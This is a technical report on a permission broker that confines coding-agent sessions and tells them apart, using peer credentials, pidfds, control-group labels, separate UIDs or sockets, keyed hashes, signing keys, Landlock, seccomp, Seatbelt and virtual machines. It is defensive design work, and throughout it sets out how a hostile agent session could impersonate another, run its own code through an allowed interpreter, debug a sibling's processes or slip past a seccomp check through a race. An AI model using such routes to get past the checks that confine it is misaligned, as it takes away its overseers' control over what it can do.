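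Boccassi describes the same order, except that the last step converts the pidfd to a PID again. A terminated process keeps its PID until its parent collects the exit status (called reaping), and the conversion gives −1 only after that. Polling is slightly stricter because a pidfd becomes readable as soon as the process terminates, according to Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open(2)*.

A broker that reads several files can instead open the directory /proc/41200, check that it belongs to the same process as the pidfd, and read the files through the directory's descriptor. Brauner recommended this method in 2020, and the kernel's source code includes a sample program for it.

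The broker should keep the pidfd until it closes the connection. It can wait on the pidfd alongside its sockets and hang up when the caller exits, so that a leftover child process can't keep using the connection. Since Linux 6.9, the pidfd has also provided a 64-bit inode number for the process, which the kernel doesn't reuse until the machine restarts. The broker can log this number with the PID, because two unrelated processes may have the same PID at different times.

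### When the caller has already gone

Before Linux 6.16, SO_PEERPIDFD failed with EINVAL if the peer's parent had already reaped it. But if the parent reaped it just after the kernel checked, the call returned a pidfd for a process that no longer existed, so programs had to handle both results.

The kernel now avoids this by registering the process with the pidfd system when it stores the peer credentials, so it can return a pidfd whether or not the process still exists (Brauner, *Merge patch series "net, pidfs"*). The broker can also use that pidfd to find out how the process exited, which may be worth recording. Brauner added the change to the branch for Linux 6.16 on 26 April 2025 (*net, pidfs*, 2025). The Linux kernel merge notes for 6.17, which extended the change to SCM_PIDFD, list the original change as already merged, so it was included in 6.16.

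A broker written for an older kernel might treat a successful call as proof that the caller exists. This assumption was never entirely safe, and it has been wrong since kernel 6.16.

Another flaw in polkit arose when a caller disappeared at this point. To decide on a request, polkit asked the D-Bus daemon for the UID of the process behind a connection, which it identified by a name that the daemon had assigned and no caller could forge. If the caller disconnected just before the lookup, the daemon replied with an error.

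GitHub Security Lab (2021) found that polkit's lookup function recorded this error but still returned TRUE, as if it had succeeded. The UID structure still contained the zeros polkit had initialized it with. Most of the code that called the function checked for the recorded error, but one path didn't and read the UID as 0, which is the superuser's UID. Because polkit allows the superuser everything, an ordinary local user could gain the superuser's powers.

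*CVE-2021-3560 polkit* (Buissart, 2021) lists versions 0.113 to 0.118 as vulnerable and gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The developers fixed the flaw in 0.119. Some Debian-based systems with the older version 0.105 were also vulnerable because their maintainers had copied the faulty change into it.

The broker must therefore refuse whenever a lookup fails, and its data structures should make refusal the default. A new connection's record should start with no session and no permissions, and the broker should fill it in only after every step of the lookup has succeeded. The UID field should start at −1, not 0. The broker should also check return values, but this would not have caught the error in polkit, where the return value itself was wrong.

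Under this rule, the broker will sometimes refuse an honest caller. If session A runs a small script that sends a request and exits without waiting for the reply, the script may be gone by the time the broker checks it. The script has to keep running until the broker answers.

### Why the executable proves so little

Once the broker knows which process called, Alice might want to grant permissions by program, using /proc/PID/exe. Ser (2020), who worked on Wayland, a display system for Linux, wanted a rule of this kind that would let only a trusted screenshot program capture the screen. He asked the kernel developers in *SO_PEERCRED and pidfd* for what later became SO_PEERPIDFD.

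Biederman objected that a reliable handle on a process doesn't make its executable trustworthy. A process can change what its exe link points to, though Brauner noted that this requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the process's user namespace. A process can also start a trusted program under a debugger and control it. Even without a debugger, someone can take over a program with bad input, so the broker would have to trust everything that had happened to the process since it started. Biederman preferred to have the caller present something that only a trusted process would have received, such as an open file descriptor, which is close to what Hardy called a capability.

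Brauner agreed about the exe link, which he called "a constant source of bugs". But he pointed out that system loggers need to identify their callers, and existing programs don't send them descriptors. A program's name is useful to a logger even if a hostile program could occasionally fake it. Biederman's objection matters much more for a broker, which would grant permissions based on that name.

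An agent can get past a rule that names an interpreter without faking anything. Suppose Alice has a maintenance script in Python, and her policy lets /usr/bin/python3 restart the database. The agent in session A writes its own script and runs it with the same interpreter. The broker gets a pidfd, reads the exe link, finds /usr/bin/python3 and confirms that the process is still running. It could also check that the interpreter's file hasn't been altered. All these checks would correctly pass, even though the request comes from code the agent wrote. The same would happen with a rule for Node.js, the shell, or git, which can run commands from a repository's configuration.

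Adding the script's name to the rule doesn't fix it, because the name comes from the command line in /proc, which a process can overwrite for itself. Even Alice's real script may load modules from a directory that the agent can write to. The working directory isn't reliable either. A process can change it, and if the sessions share a UID, session B may well be able to enter session A's repository.

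The broker should therefore treat every program that session A starts as part of session A, with the same permissions. To do this, it needs to know which session a process belongs to, and the program that launched the session can supply that information.

### Labels attached by the launcher

A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, for example to limit their memory. A new process starts in its parent's control group. If Alice's launcher puts each session in its own group, a Python script that session A starts will also be in session A's group.

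Each control group appears as a directory, and the launcher can attach extended attributes to it, which are small named values stored with a file or directory. It could label one group "session A" and the other "session B". The idea dates back at least to *A Plumber's Wish List for Linux* (2011), in which mezcalero wanted to attach such information to services run by systemd, the service manager of many Linux distributions.

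Sebastian Wick initially thought SO_PEERPIDFD was less useful than it looked. In *On the Usefulness of SO_PEERPIDFD*, Wick accepts that it removes the PID race but argues that the hard part is knowing what to look up afterwards to identify a sandboxed application. The sandboxing system Flatpak keeps an information file inside each sandbox. Snap needs a completely different procedure, and as far as Wick knew, the Firejail sandbox offered practically none. Wick thought a separate socket for each application instance was the better approach.

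By October 2025, Wick had changed his mind. Wick, in *SO_PEERPIDFD Gets More Useful*, proposes a single procedure for all sandboxes:

1. Accept the connection.
2. Get a pidfd with SO_PEERPIDFD.
3. Use the pidfd to find the caller's control group.
4. Read the label that the launcher attached to the group.

Wick concludes that services can now stop using the separate sockets. In 2024, Boccassi still listed the third step as missing from the kernel. Newer kernels can return a control group's ID from a pidfd without going through the PID.

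Alice's broker can rely on the label only if session B can't edit labels, move itself into session A's group or create a group labelled "session A". UID 1501 therefore must not own these directories, and the launcher must attach the label before it lets the agent run. The group may also disappear along with a short-lived caller. Michal (2025) raised this problem about a proposed socket option that would return the group's ID, since the receiver might get the ID of a group that no longer exists. The broker should refuse in that case too.

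Lutomirski raised a more basic objection in 2014, when developers were debating SO_PEERCGROUP, an option that would have returned the caller's control group. He argued that group membership is not a valid credential, because it doesn't stop processes outside the group from taking control of those inside through the debugging interface (comments on Corbet, 2014, *SO_PEERCGROUP*). Wick's procedure doesn't solve this problem. It reliably finds session A's label, but if session B can debug session A's processes, it can make requests through them. The label is therefore reliable evidence of which session is behind a request only if something else isolates the sessions from each other.

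Services have adopted pidfds much faster than labels. According to Boccassi, polkit, systemd and both main D-Bus daemons supported pidfds by 2024. Labels were still being prepared for in November 2025, when Kimiblock described the work on Portable, a sandbox for desktop applications. Portable already ran each application in its own subgroup and mounted that subgroup read-only so that the application couldn't change the subgroup's attributes. But its developers were waiting for the first systemd-appd specification before writing any labels, and they still had to make the sandbox hold back the application until its label was in place.

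Alice doesn't have to wait for a common format, because only her own launcher and broker need to agree on one. She could also avoid labels by starting each session as a separate systemd system service, since systemd gives every service its own control group. Since version 253, systemd has had functions that take a pidfd and return the name of the service. polkit 124 lets administrators write rules based on that name. Alice's broker could also use the name in its rules, provided that UID 1501 isn't allowed to create or change system services.

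## Telling apart agents that run as the same user

Alice's broker can use control-group labels to identify which session sent a request, but only if session B can't take over session A's processes. While both run under UID 1501, the kernel treats them as the same user, so B can read A's files and, on many systems, attach a debugger to A's processes.

Some local services don't distinguish between callers that run as the same user. Heddle's *Crate daemon* describes a single-user service for coding agents that checks callers with `SO_PEERCRED` on Linux or `getpeereid` on macOS. `getpeereid` returns the caller's effective UID and GID. These checks are enough when every caller may do the same things, but Alice lets session A restart the development database and forbids session B to do so. To tell the sessions apart, her broker needs either a boundary that the kernel enforces between them or a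 secret that only one of them holds.

### A separate UID for each session

The most direct solution is to stop running both sessions as the same user.

1. Alice's launcher picks a UID that no other session is using, such as 1501 for session A and 1502 for session B.
2. It gives each account its own workspace and starts the agent under that account.
3. It tells the broker which session each UID belongs to, over a socket that the agents can't reach.
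4. The broker reads SO_PEERCRED as before, looks up the UID in its table and refuses any UID that isn't there.

To pass as session A, session B would have to run code under UID 1501, which normally requires superuser privileges or a flaw in a program that has them. The separation protects more than the broker's socket, because the kernel also stops B from debugging A's processes and from reading files that only UID 1501 may read.

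The scheme mostly fails because of poor cleanup between sessions. If the launcher gives UID 1501 to a new session while a process from the old one is still running, that process gets the new session's permissions. Before a UID is reused, the launcher should kill every process running under it and remove its files, and the broker should close any connections from it. On Linux, systemd's `DynamicUser` setting can allocate a temporary UID for each service. The sessions can still share group 1600 to reach the broker's socket, as long as that group has no access to their workspaces.

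There is some inconvenience. The launcher needs the privilege to switch accounts, and Alice needs access to files that another account owns.

Separate UIDs don't stop sessions from communicating either. Android also isolates apps by UID, but *Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android* (Girish, Acar and colleagues, 2025) describes localhost as a channel that crosses this boundary, because any app can listen there without permission. If session A starts a development server on localhost, session B can connect to it.

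### A separate socket for each session

The sessions can keep one UID if each has its own socket and can't reach the other's.

1. The broker creates /run/permbroker/a/sock and /run/permbroker/b/sock, and records which session each listening socket serves.
2. The launcher gives each session its own mount namespace, a separate view of the file system that includes that session's socket directory and not the other's.
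3. When a connection arrives, the broker identifies the session by the listening socket that accepted it.
4. When the session ends, the broker closes its connections and its listening socket.

The broker doesn't have to look up a PID, so this works on older kernels and for a script that sends a request and exits immediately. The launcher should mount the socket's directory rather than the socket file, because a mounted file would still refer to the old socket after the broker restarts and creates a new one.

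Wick describes the same arrangement for desktop applications. Flatpak creates a socket for each running application and attaches to it the name of the sandboxing system, the application's ID and the instance's ID. The Wayland display system has a protocol for this. The arrangement works only if the application can't also reach the service's normal socket, where it would look like any other program on the host.

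To reach A's socket, session B would have to escape its mount namespace or find another path. File permissions won't stop it, since both sessions use UID 1501. /proc provides one such path, because it contains a link to each process's view of the file system. If B can see A's processes there and the kernel lets B follow one of their links, B can reach the socket. The launcher should also give each session its own PID namespace with a matching /proc, and must prevent debugging between sessions.

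### A connection inherited from the launcher

A session doesn't need a socket path if it starts with a connection already open. The launcher calls `socketpair`, sends one end to the broker with the name "session A", and starts the agent with the other end as, for example, descriptor 3. The broker attributes everything that arrives on its end to session A. Session B has no path to connect to, so it would need a copy of A's descriptor to send requests as A.

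The Wayland project discusses this method in *A security context implementation for authenticating and/or authorizing clients*. A display server can create an authorised connection and give a client the connection's descriptor number in the environment variable WAYLAND_SOCKET. The server has to prepare and start the client itself, so the method doesn't suit clients that users start on their own. This limitation matters little to Alice because her launcher already starts every session.

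The most likely failure is that the launcher opens session A's pair and then starts session B without closing A's end, so B inherits the connection. The launcher should mark every descriptor close-on-exec and pass on only the one the new session needs. A process that is allowed to debug another can also copy its descriptors through the debugging interface.

Programs in session A that share a single connection can also mix their messages if they write at the same time, and the session can't reconnect if the broker restarts. A small helper process inside the session can hold the connection and forward requests from A's other programs.

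### A shared token and a keyed hash

If the sessions have to share one socket, each can prove its identity with a secret. The launcher generates a random token for each session and gives copies to the session and the broker. Session A could send the token with each request, but then anyone who saw one request could make others. A keyed hash avoids this. It combines a secret and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the secret. HMAC-SHA256 is the usual choice:

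```
code = HMAC-SHA256(token_A, nonce || timestamp || request)
```

The nonce is a random number used once, and `||` joins the fields. Each field needs a fixed or stated length, because different field values could otherwise join into the same bytes. The broker computes the code with its own copy of the token and compares the result with the code in the request. It refuses a request that is too old. It also refuses one that reuses a nonce, because a copied request would otherwise remain usable until it expired.

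On macOS, OpenClaw uses a keyed hash to authenticate one of its own programs to another. A background service receives a request to run a command and forwards it over a Unix domain socket to the OpenClaw app, which asks the user if necessary and runs the command. The app checks the caller's UID and also requires an HMAC-SHA256 response based on a token the two programs share.

The HMAC covers the nonce, the timestamp and the text of the request. OpenClaw's *fix(macos): harden exec approval socket auth* changed how the app compares HMACs. An ordinary string comparison can stop at the first difference, so its timing may reveal how much of a guess was correct. The new comparison checks the whole HMAC whenever the lengths match.

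According to *exec approvals*, the token is stored in ~/.openclaw/exec-approvals.json, the same file that lists the commands each agent may run. A process that can read the file can authenticate to the app, and one that can write to it can change the rules. The token also doesn't distinguish one agent from another. All requests use the same token, so a process that has it could presumably put any agent ID in its request. The documentation describes approvals as "not a per-user auth boundary".

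The code should also cover the intended recipient. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes approvals that didn't name the machine they were for, so someone could reuse an approval for one machine on another that the same operator controlled. Alice would have the same problem if she ran two brokers that accepted the same token and didn't include the broker's name in the hash.

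### A signing key for each session

With a token, the broker stores the same secret as the session. With digital signatures, session A instead signs its requests with a private key, and the broker checks the signatures with the matching public key. A public key can't create signatures, so someone who steals the broker's list of public keys still can't make a request.

Commey uses this scheme in ZTAC, with a new name for each sandboxed session, a "cell". Every cell has its own key pair for Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, and the cell's ID comes from a hash of its public key. Session B can't claim A's ID without A's private key. With illustrative field names, a request might look like this before signing:

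```json
{
  "tool": "read",
  "params": {"path": "config.txt"},
  "intent": "needed for the tests",
  "timestamp": 1791374400,
  "nonce": "5be1c07a92d34f6688e0a1f47c3d9b12"
}
```

JSON allows the same fields in any order, so both sides sort them first to make sure that they sign and check the same bytes. The broker then takes these steps:

1. Verify the signature, and check that Alice has enrolled the public key.
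2. Refuse a timestamp more than 30 seconds old, more than 1 second ahead of the broker's clock, or earlier than the broker's own start.
3. Refuse a nonce or request ID that it has already seen within that window.
4. Write the nonce and request ID to a replay log, and wait until they are on disk.
5. Check that this session may use the requested tool.

The window and the nonce depend on each other. Because the timestamp check refuses any request older than 30 seconds, the broker can forget old nonces instead of remembering every one for ever. At 10 requests a second, it has to remember about 10 × 30 = 300 of them. If nonces are 128 bits long, the chance that any two of 300 legitimate requests share one by accident is about 300² ÷ 2^129, or 1.3 × 10^−34.

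The broker needs the replay log on disk because it loses its memory when it restarts. Refusing requests signed before the restart stops most replays, but the one-second tolerance for timestamps leaves a gap. Suppose session A's clock is 0.8 seconds fast. At 12:00:00.0 it sends a request to restart the database, timestamped 12:00:00.8. The broker accepts the request, crashes, and is running again at 12:00:00.5. If the request is then replayed, its timestamp is later than the broker's restart, so the broker can recognize it as a copy only by finding its nonce on disk. Commey found and closed a replay gap of this kind while building ZTAC. Waiting for the disk takes up most of the time needed to handle a simple request.

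In Commey's tests, five attacks on the request protocol all succeeded against a tool allowlist, with or without a command sandbox, and all failed against ZTAC. Turning off authentication let an attacker impersonate another session, use an unenrolled key, and alter a request. Turning off the freshness checks let the other two attacks through, a replay and a replay after a restart. These results are good evidence that each check blocks the attacks it is meant to block. They don't cover stolen keys, because Commey assumes that an attacker never has another session's private key.

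That assumption depends on ZTAC's sandbox. The socket has mode 0600, so any process running as the same user can connect, and for the same reason file permissions can't hide A's key from B. The sandbox lets a session read its own private key and little else. In a version without the sandbox, the agent's process could read another session's files. A signing key under a shared UID therefore needs about as much isolation as a separate socket does.

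Each session also needs its own key. AGNTCY's *Security Notes* describes SHADI, a library for protecting agents' secrets, which derives each agent's Ed25519 key from its user's key material and the agent's name. If Alice started two sessions of an agent called "coder", both would have the same key, and the broker couldn't tell them apart. Her launcher should generate a random key pair for each session and remove the public key from the broker's list when the session ends.

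### Code signatures on macOS

On a Mac, a broker can also check who made the calling program. A developer signs a program with a certificate from Apple, and the signature includes a Team ID that identifies the developer's organisation. macOS can read the Team ID from a running process and detect whether the program has changed since the developer signed it.

Brokers on macOS often exist because of Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC), another feature that depends on signatures. Under TCC, macOS prompts the user before an application may record the screen, use the microphone or control other applications, and stores the answer for that application. A command-line agent would need these permissions granted to whichever program started it. OpenClaw instead has one signed app hold them all, and keeps the app's identity the same between versions so that macOS continues to recognise it.

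Peekaboo, a tool for taking screenshots and operating Mac applications, works similarly. An app with the necessary permissions listens on a Unix domain socket, and a command-line program sends it requests, one per connection. For each caller, the app gets the PID through LOCAL_PEERPID, asks macOS for the Team ID in that process's code signature, and refuses the caller if that ID isn't on its list. Developers can turn off this check for callers with the same UID, but only in debug builds.

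The list blocks programs that session B wrote itself, but B can still run the signed `peekaboo` command, just as session A can. Both sessions would start the same file with the same Team ID. The developer signed that file before either session existed, so the signature identifies the program and its developer but not which session started it or why. The signature would still be valid if a prompt injection made B take a screenshot of Alice's password manager.

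Peekaboo has two smaller problems for anyone adapting it. The app looks up the signature by PID, so another process might have that number by the time macOS answers. Using the audit token from LOCAL_PEERTOKEN for the lookup would be safer. The app also keeps its most recent snapshot of each application in memory and lets later requests use it without giving an ID, so two sessions could act on each other's snapshots by accident.

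### Identity from the working directory

Thrum, a messaging service for coding agents, tries to recognise callers without giving them secrets. Before version 0.9.0, it accepted whatever agent ID a request contained. Thrum's *Local Security Model* gives the example of a script in /tmp that could use the coordinator's ID to delete the coordinator's entire message history.

Thrum now gets the caller's PID from the kernel, finds that process's working directory, and searches upwards for the git repository or worktree (an additional working copy of a repository) that contains it. If an agent has registered that worktree, Thrum identifies the caller as that agent. Thrum repeats this lookup, which takes about a millisecond, for every request because an agent may register after connecting. It rejects a request whose agent ID doesn't match the result.

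According to the documentation, the client can't influence this lookup, but a process can change its working directory. When Thrum refuses an unidentified caller, it returns an error message with advice to move to a registered worktree and try again. This advice helps a person who ran a command in the wrong place, but session B could use it too.

Two exceptions weaken the check further. If several agents share a worktree, Thrum accepts a caller's claim to be any of them. If Thrum can't get the caller's PID or read its working directory, perhaps because the caller has already exited, it falls back to the agent ID in the request. The developers added this fallback in version 0.9.1 so that Thrum wouldn't reject callers just because it couldn't classify them. A permission broker should reject such callers.

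Thrum's *System Architecture* lists a stronger check before the worktree lookup, in which Thrum follows the caller's parent processes until it finds a PID recorded for an agent. But according to Thrum's *Agent Identity & Registration*, that PID is stored in a file in the agent's worktree, and Thrum replaces it when the old process has died. Any agent that can edit the file can presumably change which agent Thrum identifies as the caller. Thrum's method keeps honest agents from mixing up their messages, which may be all its users need, but it isn't strong enough to decide who may use a deploy key.

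### When session B gets A's token and connection

Suppose session B finds a copy of session A's token in a log file and later gets a descriptor for A's open connection to the broker. The descriptor refers to the same connection A is using, so B can send requests and read replies on it.

| Scheme | B has A's token | B also has A's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate UID | Holds | Fails |
| Separate socket | Holds | Fails |
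| Inherited socket pair | Holds | Fails |
| Token with keyed hash | Fails | Fails |
| Signing key | Holds | Holds for requests, but B can read replies |

The token is useless against the first three schemes because the broker doesn't check it. Depending on the scheme, a new connection from B still has UID 1502, arrives at B's socket, or comes through B's pair. With the keyed hash, B can compute a valid code for any request, and neither the nonce nor the expiry time prevents this, because B's requests are new.

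If agent B obtains session A's connection to the broker, the broker will treat B's requests as A's, even if the agents use separate UIDs, separate sockets or inherited socket pairs. With separate UIDs, though, B would have trouble getting the descriptor unless A sent it or the launcher leaked it.

Signatures stop B from using A's permissions because B can't sign as A. If B signs with its own key, it gets only its own permissions, and if it resends one of A's requests, the broker recognises the nonce. But B can take a reply before A reads it, even if the reply contains a file that only A may see. B can also make A's messages unreadable by writing fragments between them. To protect the replies, the broker would have to encrypt them so that only session A can decrypt them.

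If B copied the descriptor by debugging A's process, B could probably also read the private key from that process's memory, so signatures would fail to tell the two agents apart as well. No scheme can stop a compromised session A from signing B's requests itself.

Combining a separate socket with a signing key is stronger than either alone, because B would need both A's key and access to A's socket to make requests as A. Alice probably doesn't need both. Her launcher already starts agents under another account, so giving each session its own UID is a small change and gives her the most protection for the least code in the broker.

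| Situation | Suitable choice | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher can switch accounts | Separate UID | Stopping every old process before reusing a UID |
| Containers or sandboxes share a UID | Separate socket mounted into each | No path to another session's socket or processes |
| One launcher starts every agent | Inherited socket pair | Closing descriptors that belong to other sessions |
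| Sessions must share a socket | Signing key, with replay protection | A sandbox that hides each private key from other sessions |
| A session's connection might leak | Separate UID or socket, plus a signing key | Encrypting replies if their contents are secret |
| All agents may do the same things | UID check, with a token if some programs under that UID should be kept out | Keeping the token where those programs can't read it |
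| A Mac app holds privacy permissions | Code-signature check plus one of the session schemes above | Treating the signature as evidence about the program only |
| Trusted agents need to avoid mix-ups | Working directory | Never using it to grant permissions |

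## Leaving the agent no route around the broker

The broker can apply the right rules to session A, but only to requests it receives. If session A can open .env itself, it doesn't need to send a request. Complete mediation therefore requires the launcher to remove every way around the broker before it starts the agent.

| What the session must lose | On Linux | On macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to files | Separate UID, with Landlock or a mount namespace | Seatbelt |
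| Network access | Network namespace; Landlock for TCP and UDP | Seatbelt |
| Other local sockets | Mount namespace or Landlock for sockets with a path; network namespace or Landlock for abstract sockets | Seatbelt |
| Signals to the broker and control of it through a debugger | Separate UID; Landlock; PID namespace | Separate UID; Seatbelt |
| Write access to the policy and logs | Separate UID | Separate UID; Seatbelt |
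| New privileges from set-user-ID programs | The `no_new_privs` setting | Seatbelt |

The agent also has to reach its language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. Giving the agent an open network connection for this would let it bypass the broker. Commey sends the model traffic through the broker and lists the provider's address in the policy like any other destination.

### What each Linux mechanism covers

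A separate UID already closes many routes around the broker. UID 1501 can't change a policy file that belongs to Alice or a log that belongs to the broker, and the kernel won't let it signal or debug a process running under UID 990. But Linux doesn't normally restrict network access by UID, and every account can read many of the files on a typical system. Session A also owns its workspace, which contains .env.

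Landlock, a Linux feature, can take away that access. It lets a process give up permissions for itself and every process it later starts. It needs no superuser privileges, and most distributions enable it by default, according to *Sandbox IDs with Landlock* (Salaün, 2025). The process lists the kinds of access Landlock should control, adds exceptions for particular directories or ports, and applies the rules. Landlock then refuses any listed access without an exception, but does not restrict unlisted kinds. The process can tighten the rules later but cannot loosen them.

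Alice's launcher could run this code after switching to UID 1501:

```c
int abi = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
                                  LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION);
if (abi < 10)
    return REFUSE;

struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
    .handled_access_fs  = ALL_FILE_RIGHTS,
    .handled_access_net = ALL_NETWORK_RIGHTS,
    .scoped = LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET
            | LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL,
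};
int rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof attr, 0);

allow(rules, "/usr", READ_AND_EXECUTE);
allow(rules, "/run/permbroker", LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_RESOLVE_UNIX);

prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rules, 0);
execv(agent_program, agent_args);
```

`allow` and the names without a LANDLOCK prefix are placeholders. A real agent would need a few more read-only directories. The code omits most error handling, but if any step fails, the launcher must stop before `execv`.

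The second exception lets session A connect to sockets in the broker's directory, /run/permbroker. Noack (2026) introduced this right in *landlock*, making it possible to allow a socket by its path. A later version of the change, *landlock* (2026), restricts only connections that lead out of the sandbox, so a test server and its client inside session A can still use their own socket. The exception covers everything in /run/permbroker, so Alice should put any socket for administering the broker in a different directory.

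Landlock checks most file access when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write, so a descriptor that the launcher opened before the rules took effect still works afterward. Ostia's sandboxed programs start with only standard input, output and error open, and Alice's launcher should likewise close every descriptor the agent doesn't need.

How much Landlock can restrict depends on the kernel. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, gives the interface version that introduced each kind of restriction:

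| Landlock version | What it can restrict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Files |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 6 | Signals and abstract sockets |
| 9 | Unix domain sockets with a path |
| 10 | UDP ports |

The documentation recommends using whatever the running kernel supports, and its example program keeps running if Landlock is missing. This makes sense for developers who want extra protection against bugs in their own programs. Alice's design depends on the restrictions, so her launcher does not start the agent without them unless other mechanisms close the same routes.

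Landlock also solves a remaining problem with identifying sessions by control group, a method that fails if session B can debug session A's processes. A process under Landlock can debug only processes in its own sandbox or one nested inside it. If each session has its own sandbox, session B can't take over A's processes this way, even if both sessions share a UID.

seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls. A filter sees which call a process is making and the numbers passed to it, but it can't follow a pointer into the process's memory. It can refuse to create any socket except a Unix domain socket, because a number specifies the socket's type. It can't tell the broker's socket from Docker's, because the path is in memory. Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter* puts it bluntly: "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Its purpose is to reduce how much of the kernel a program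 can reach. Alice's filter should also block io_uring, an interface through which programs can submit file and network operations without making the usual system calls.

Namespaces hide resources from the session. In a network namespace with no connection to the outside, session A has no internet access and can't reach session B's development server on localhost or the host's abstract sockets. It can still reach the broker, because the broker's socket has a path in the file system. The network namespace also covers protocols that Landlock has no rules for, such as ICMP, which `ping` uses. A mount namespace can contain just the agent's software and the broker's socket directory, and a PID namespace keeps session A from addressing processes outside that namespace.

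### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS doesn't have these Linux features, but its kernel has a sandbox called Seatbelt, which restricts a process according to a written profile. ZTAC's profile for an agent denies everything by default and then allows four things:

- reading the system libraries needed to load the program
- reading the session's private key
- executing the agent's own program file
- connecting to the broker's socket

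In Commey's design, the agent runs in a sandbox that stops it from reading its workspace, opening a network connection, signalling another process or starting another program. It can still read file metadata, such as a file's size. Even `git status` has to go through the broker, which starts git in a separate sandbox. Without the agent's sandbox, the broker would control only the operations the agent chose to send it.

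### A confined process or container on the host

Running the agent directly on Alice's workstation is fast, and peer credentials work as described earlier. The launcher only has to make sure that no agent code runs before the restrictions are in place. Wang and Zheng (2026) describe Sandlock, a Linux sandbox for agent code in which the new process waits until its supervisor is ready before it starts the untrusted program. On their workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. That difference would be noticeable with an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

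A container combines namespaces, a seccomp filter and a packaged file system. It can run session A safely, but only if Alice doesn't undo the isolation through its settings. Sharing the host's network, mounting her home directory or running the container in privileged mode would each restore access that the launcher was supposed to remove.

Wang and Zheng tested ten cases of permitted and forbidden access, and Sandlock handled all ten correctly. The tests confirm that the rules work, but they are weak evidence that Sandlock would withstand an attacker trying to break them. A confined process and a container both use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the agent escape. Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock isn't meant to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine when several hostile users share a computer. Alice assumes that her agents are hostile,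 so she also has reason to consider a virtual machine.

### A virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to escape the machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and the supervisor, the program that checks its requests, in another. The supervisor does the job of a permission broker. The paper uses the word "broker" for a small, untrusted helper next to the agent, which this report calls the "relay" to avoid confusion.

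1. A launcher in the agent's machine receives a port number, a TLS certificate and a private key, and starts the relay. TLS is the protocol that protects web traffic.
2. The supervisor connects to the relay through a virtual-machine socket, a channel for programs in different virtual machines or on the host. The relay authenticates itself with the certificate.
3. The supervisor sends the file policy, and the relay starts the agent under seccomp and Landlock.
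4. When the agent tries to open a network connection, the relay forwards the request. The supervisor checks it and, if the policy allows it, opens the real connection from its own machine.

SO_PEERCRED can't identify the agent across this boundary. It returns credentials recorded by a kernel that manages both processes, but here each end has its own kernel. PID 41200 in the agent's machine doesn't identify the same process in the supervisor's kernel. The relay could send the PID and UID as data, but the supervisor would then have to trust the agent's kernel, and Airlock's designers assume that the agent may control that kernel.

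Similarly, the certificate can't show which program in an agent's machine made a request, because an agent that has taken over the machine can use the relay's private key. Airlock doesn't rely on the certificate for this. The supervisor treats everything from the machine as an untrusted request and checks it against the policy. If Alice used this design, she would need a separate virtual machine for each session, because a compromised session could impersonate any other in the same machine.

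The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. Its network traffic and file access go through two virtual devices, both handled by programs in the supervisor's machine. The file policy therefore still applies if the agent escapes from Landlock or replaces the relay. The supervisor's machine also keeps the log and sends its records to an append-only service elsewhere, so records already sent survive if an attacker takes over the supervisor.

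Airlock also protects both virtual machines from the host, using an Arm processor feature that isolates their memory from the host's operating system. Alice trusts her workstation, so she may not need that. She could run the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and the broker on the host, as long as the virtual machine had no other network connection or shared folder. She would then depend on the software that runs the virtual machine, and attackers have found flaws in such software too.

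No commercial processor with the Arm feature was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues estimated the cost on a development board that emulated it. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with everything in one virtual machine and then with the supervisor in a second one:

| Mean time per task | One machine | Two machines | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% |

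The whole task slowed down much less, by about 7%, because model calls took over 70% of the time. This figure is rough because the agent took different numbers of steps in different runs, and the disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% sooner with two machines. A fairer measure is local work per step, which rose by 28%. Large transfers slowed more, with socket throughput 51–70% lower. Turning on the external log raised the mean task time to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new HTTPS connection waited until the service had stored its record.

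### Asking the broker or intercepting system calls

A confined session still needs a way to send operations to the broker. The simplest is a client library that sends explicit requests over the broker's socket. When the model calls the agent's file tool to read config.txt, the tool calls the library instead of opening the file.

The broker doesn't have to trust the library, because if an attacker replaces it, the replacement can send only the same kinds of request, and the broker checks them in the same way. Explicit requests are also easier to judge. Alice can understand "push this branch to this server", but would struggle to approve the many file and network operations that git performs along the way. But existing programs don't use the library, so if session A runs a test program that tries to open a file in the ordinary way, the kernel blocks the attempt.

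Interception lets programs work with the broker without changes. On Linux, a seccomp filter can pause a system call and notify a supervising process. The supervisor can then return an error, perform the operation itself and return the result, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

Telling the kernel to continue is dangerous when the supervisor's decision depends on something in the caller's memory. Suppose a program in session A calls `connect`, and the destination address is in its memory:

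1. The supervisor reads the address and finds a server that the policy allows.
2. Another thread in session A changes the address.
3. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue.
4. The kernel reads the address again and connects to the other server.

This is a check-to-use race, and reading the memory more carefully in the first step doesn't remove it. The Linux man page *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that the notification mechanism is not intended for implementing security policy.

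Sandlock avoids the race by never letting the original `connect` continue. Its supervisor copies the address once and checks that copy. It then duplicates the program's socket and connects it to the checked address itself. It also confirms that the paused call still exists, in case the program has exited and the memory now belongs to something else.

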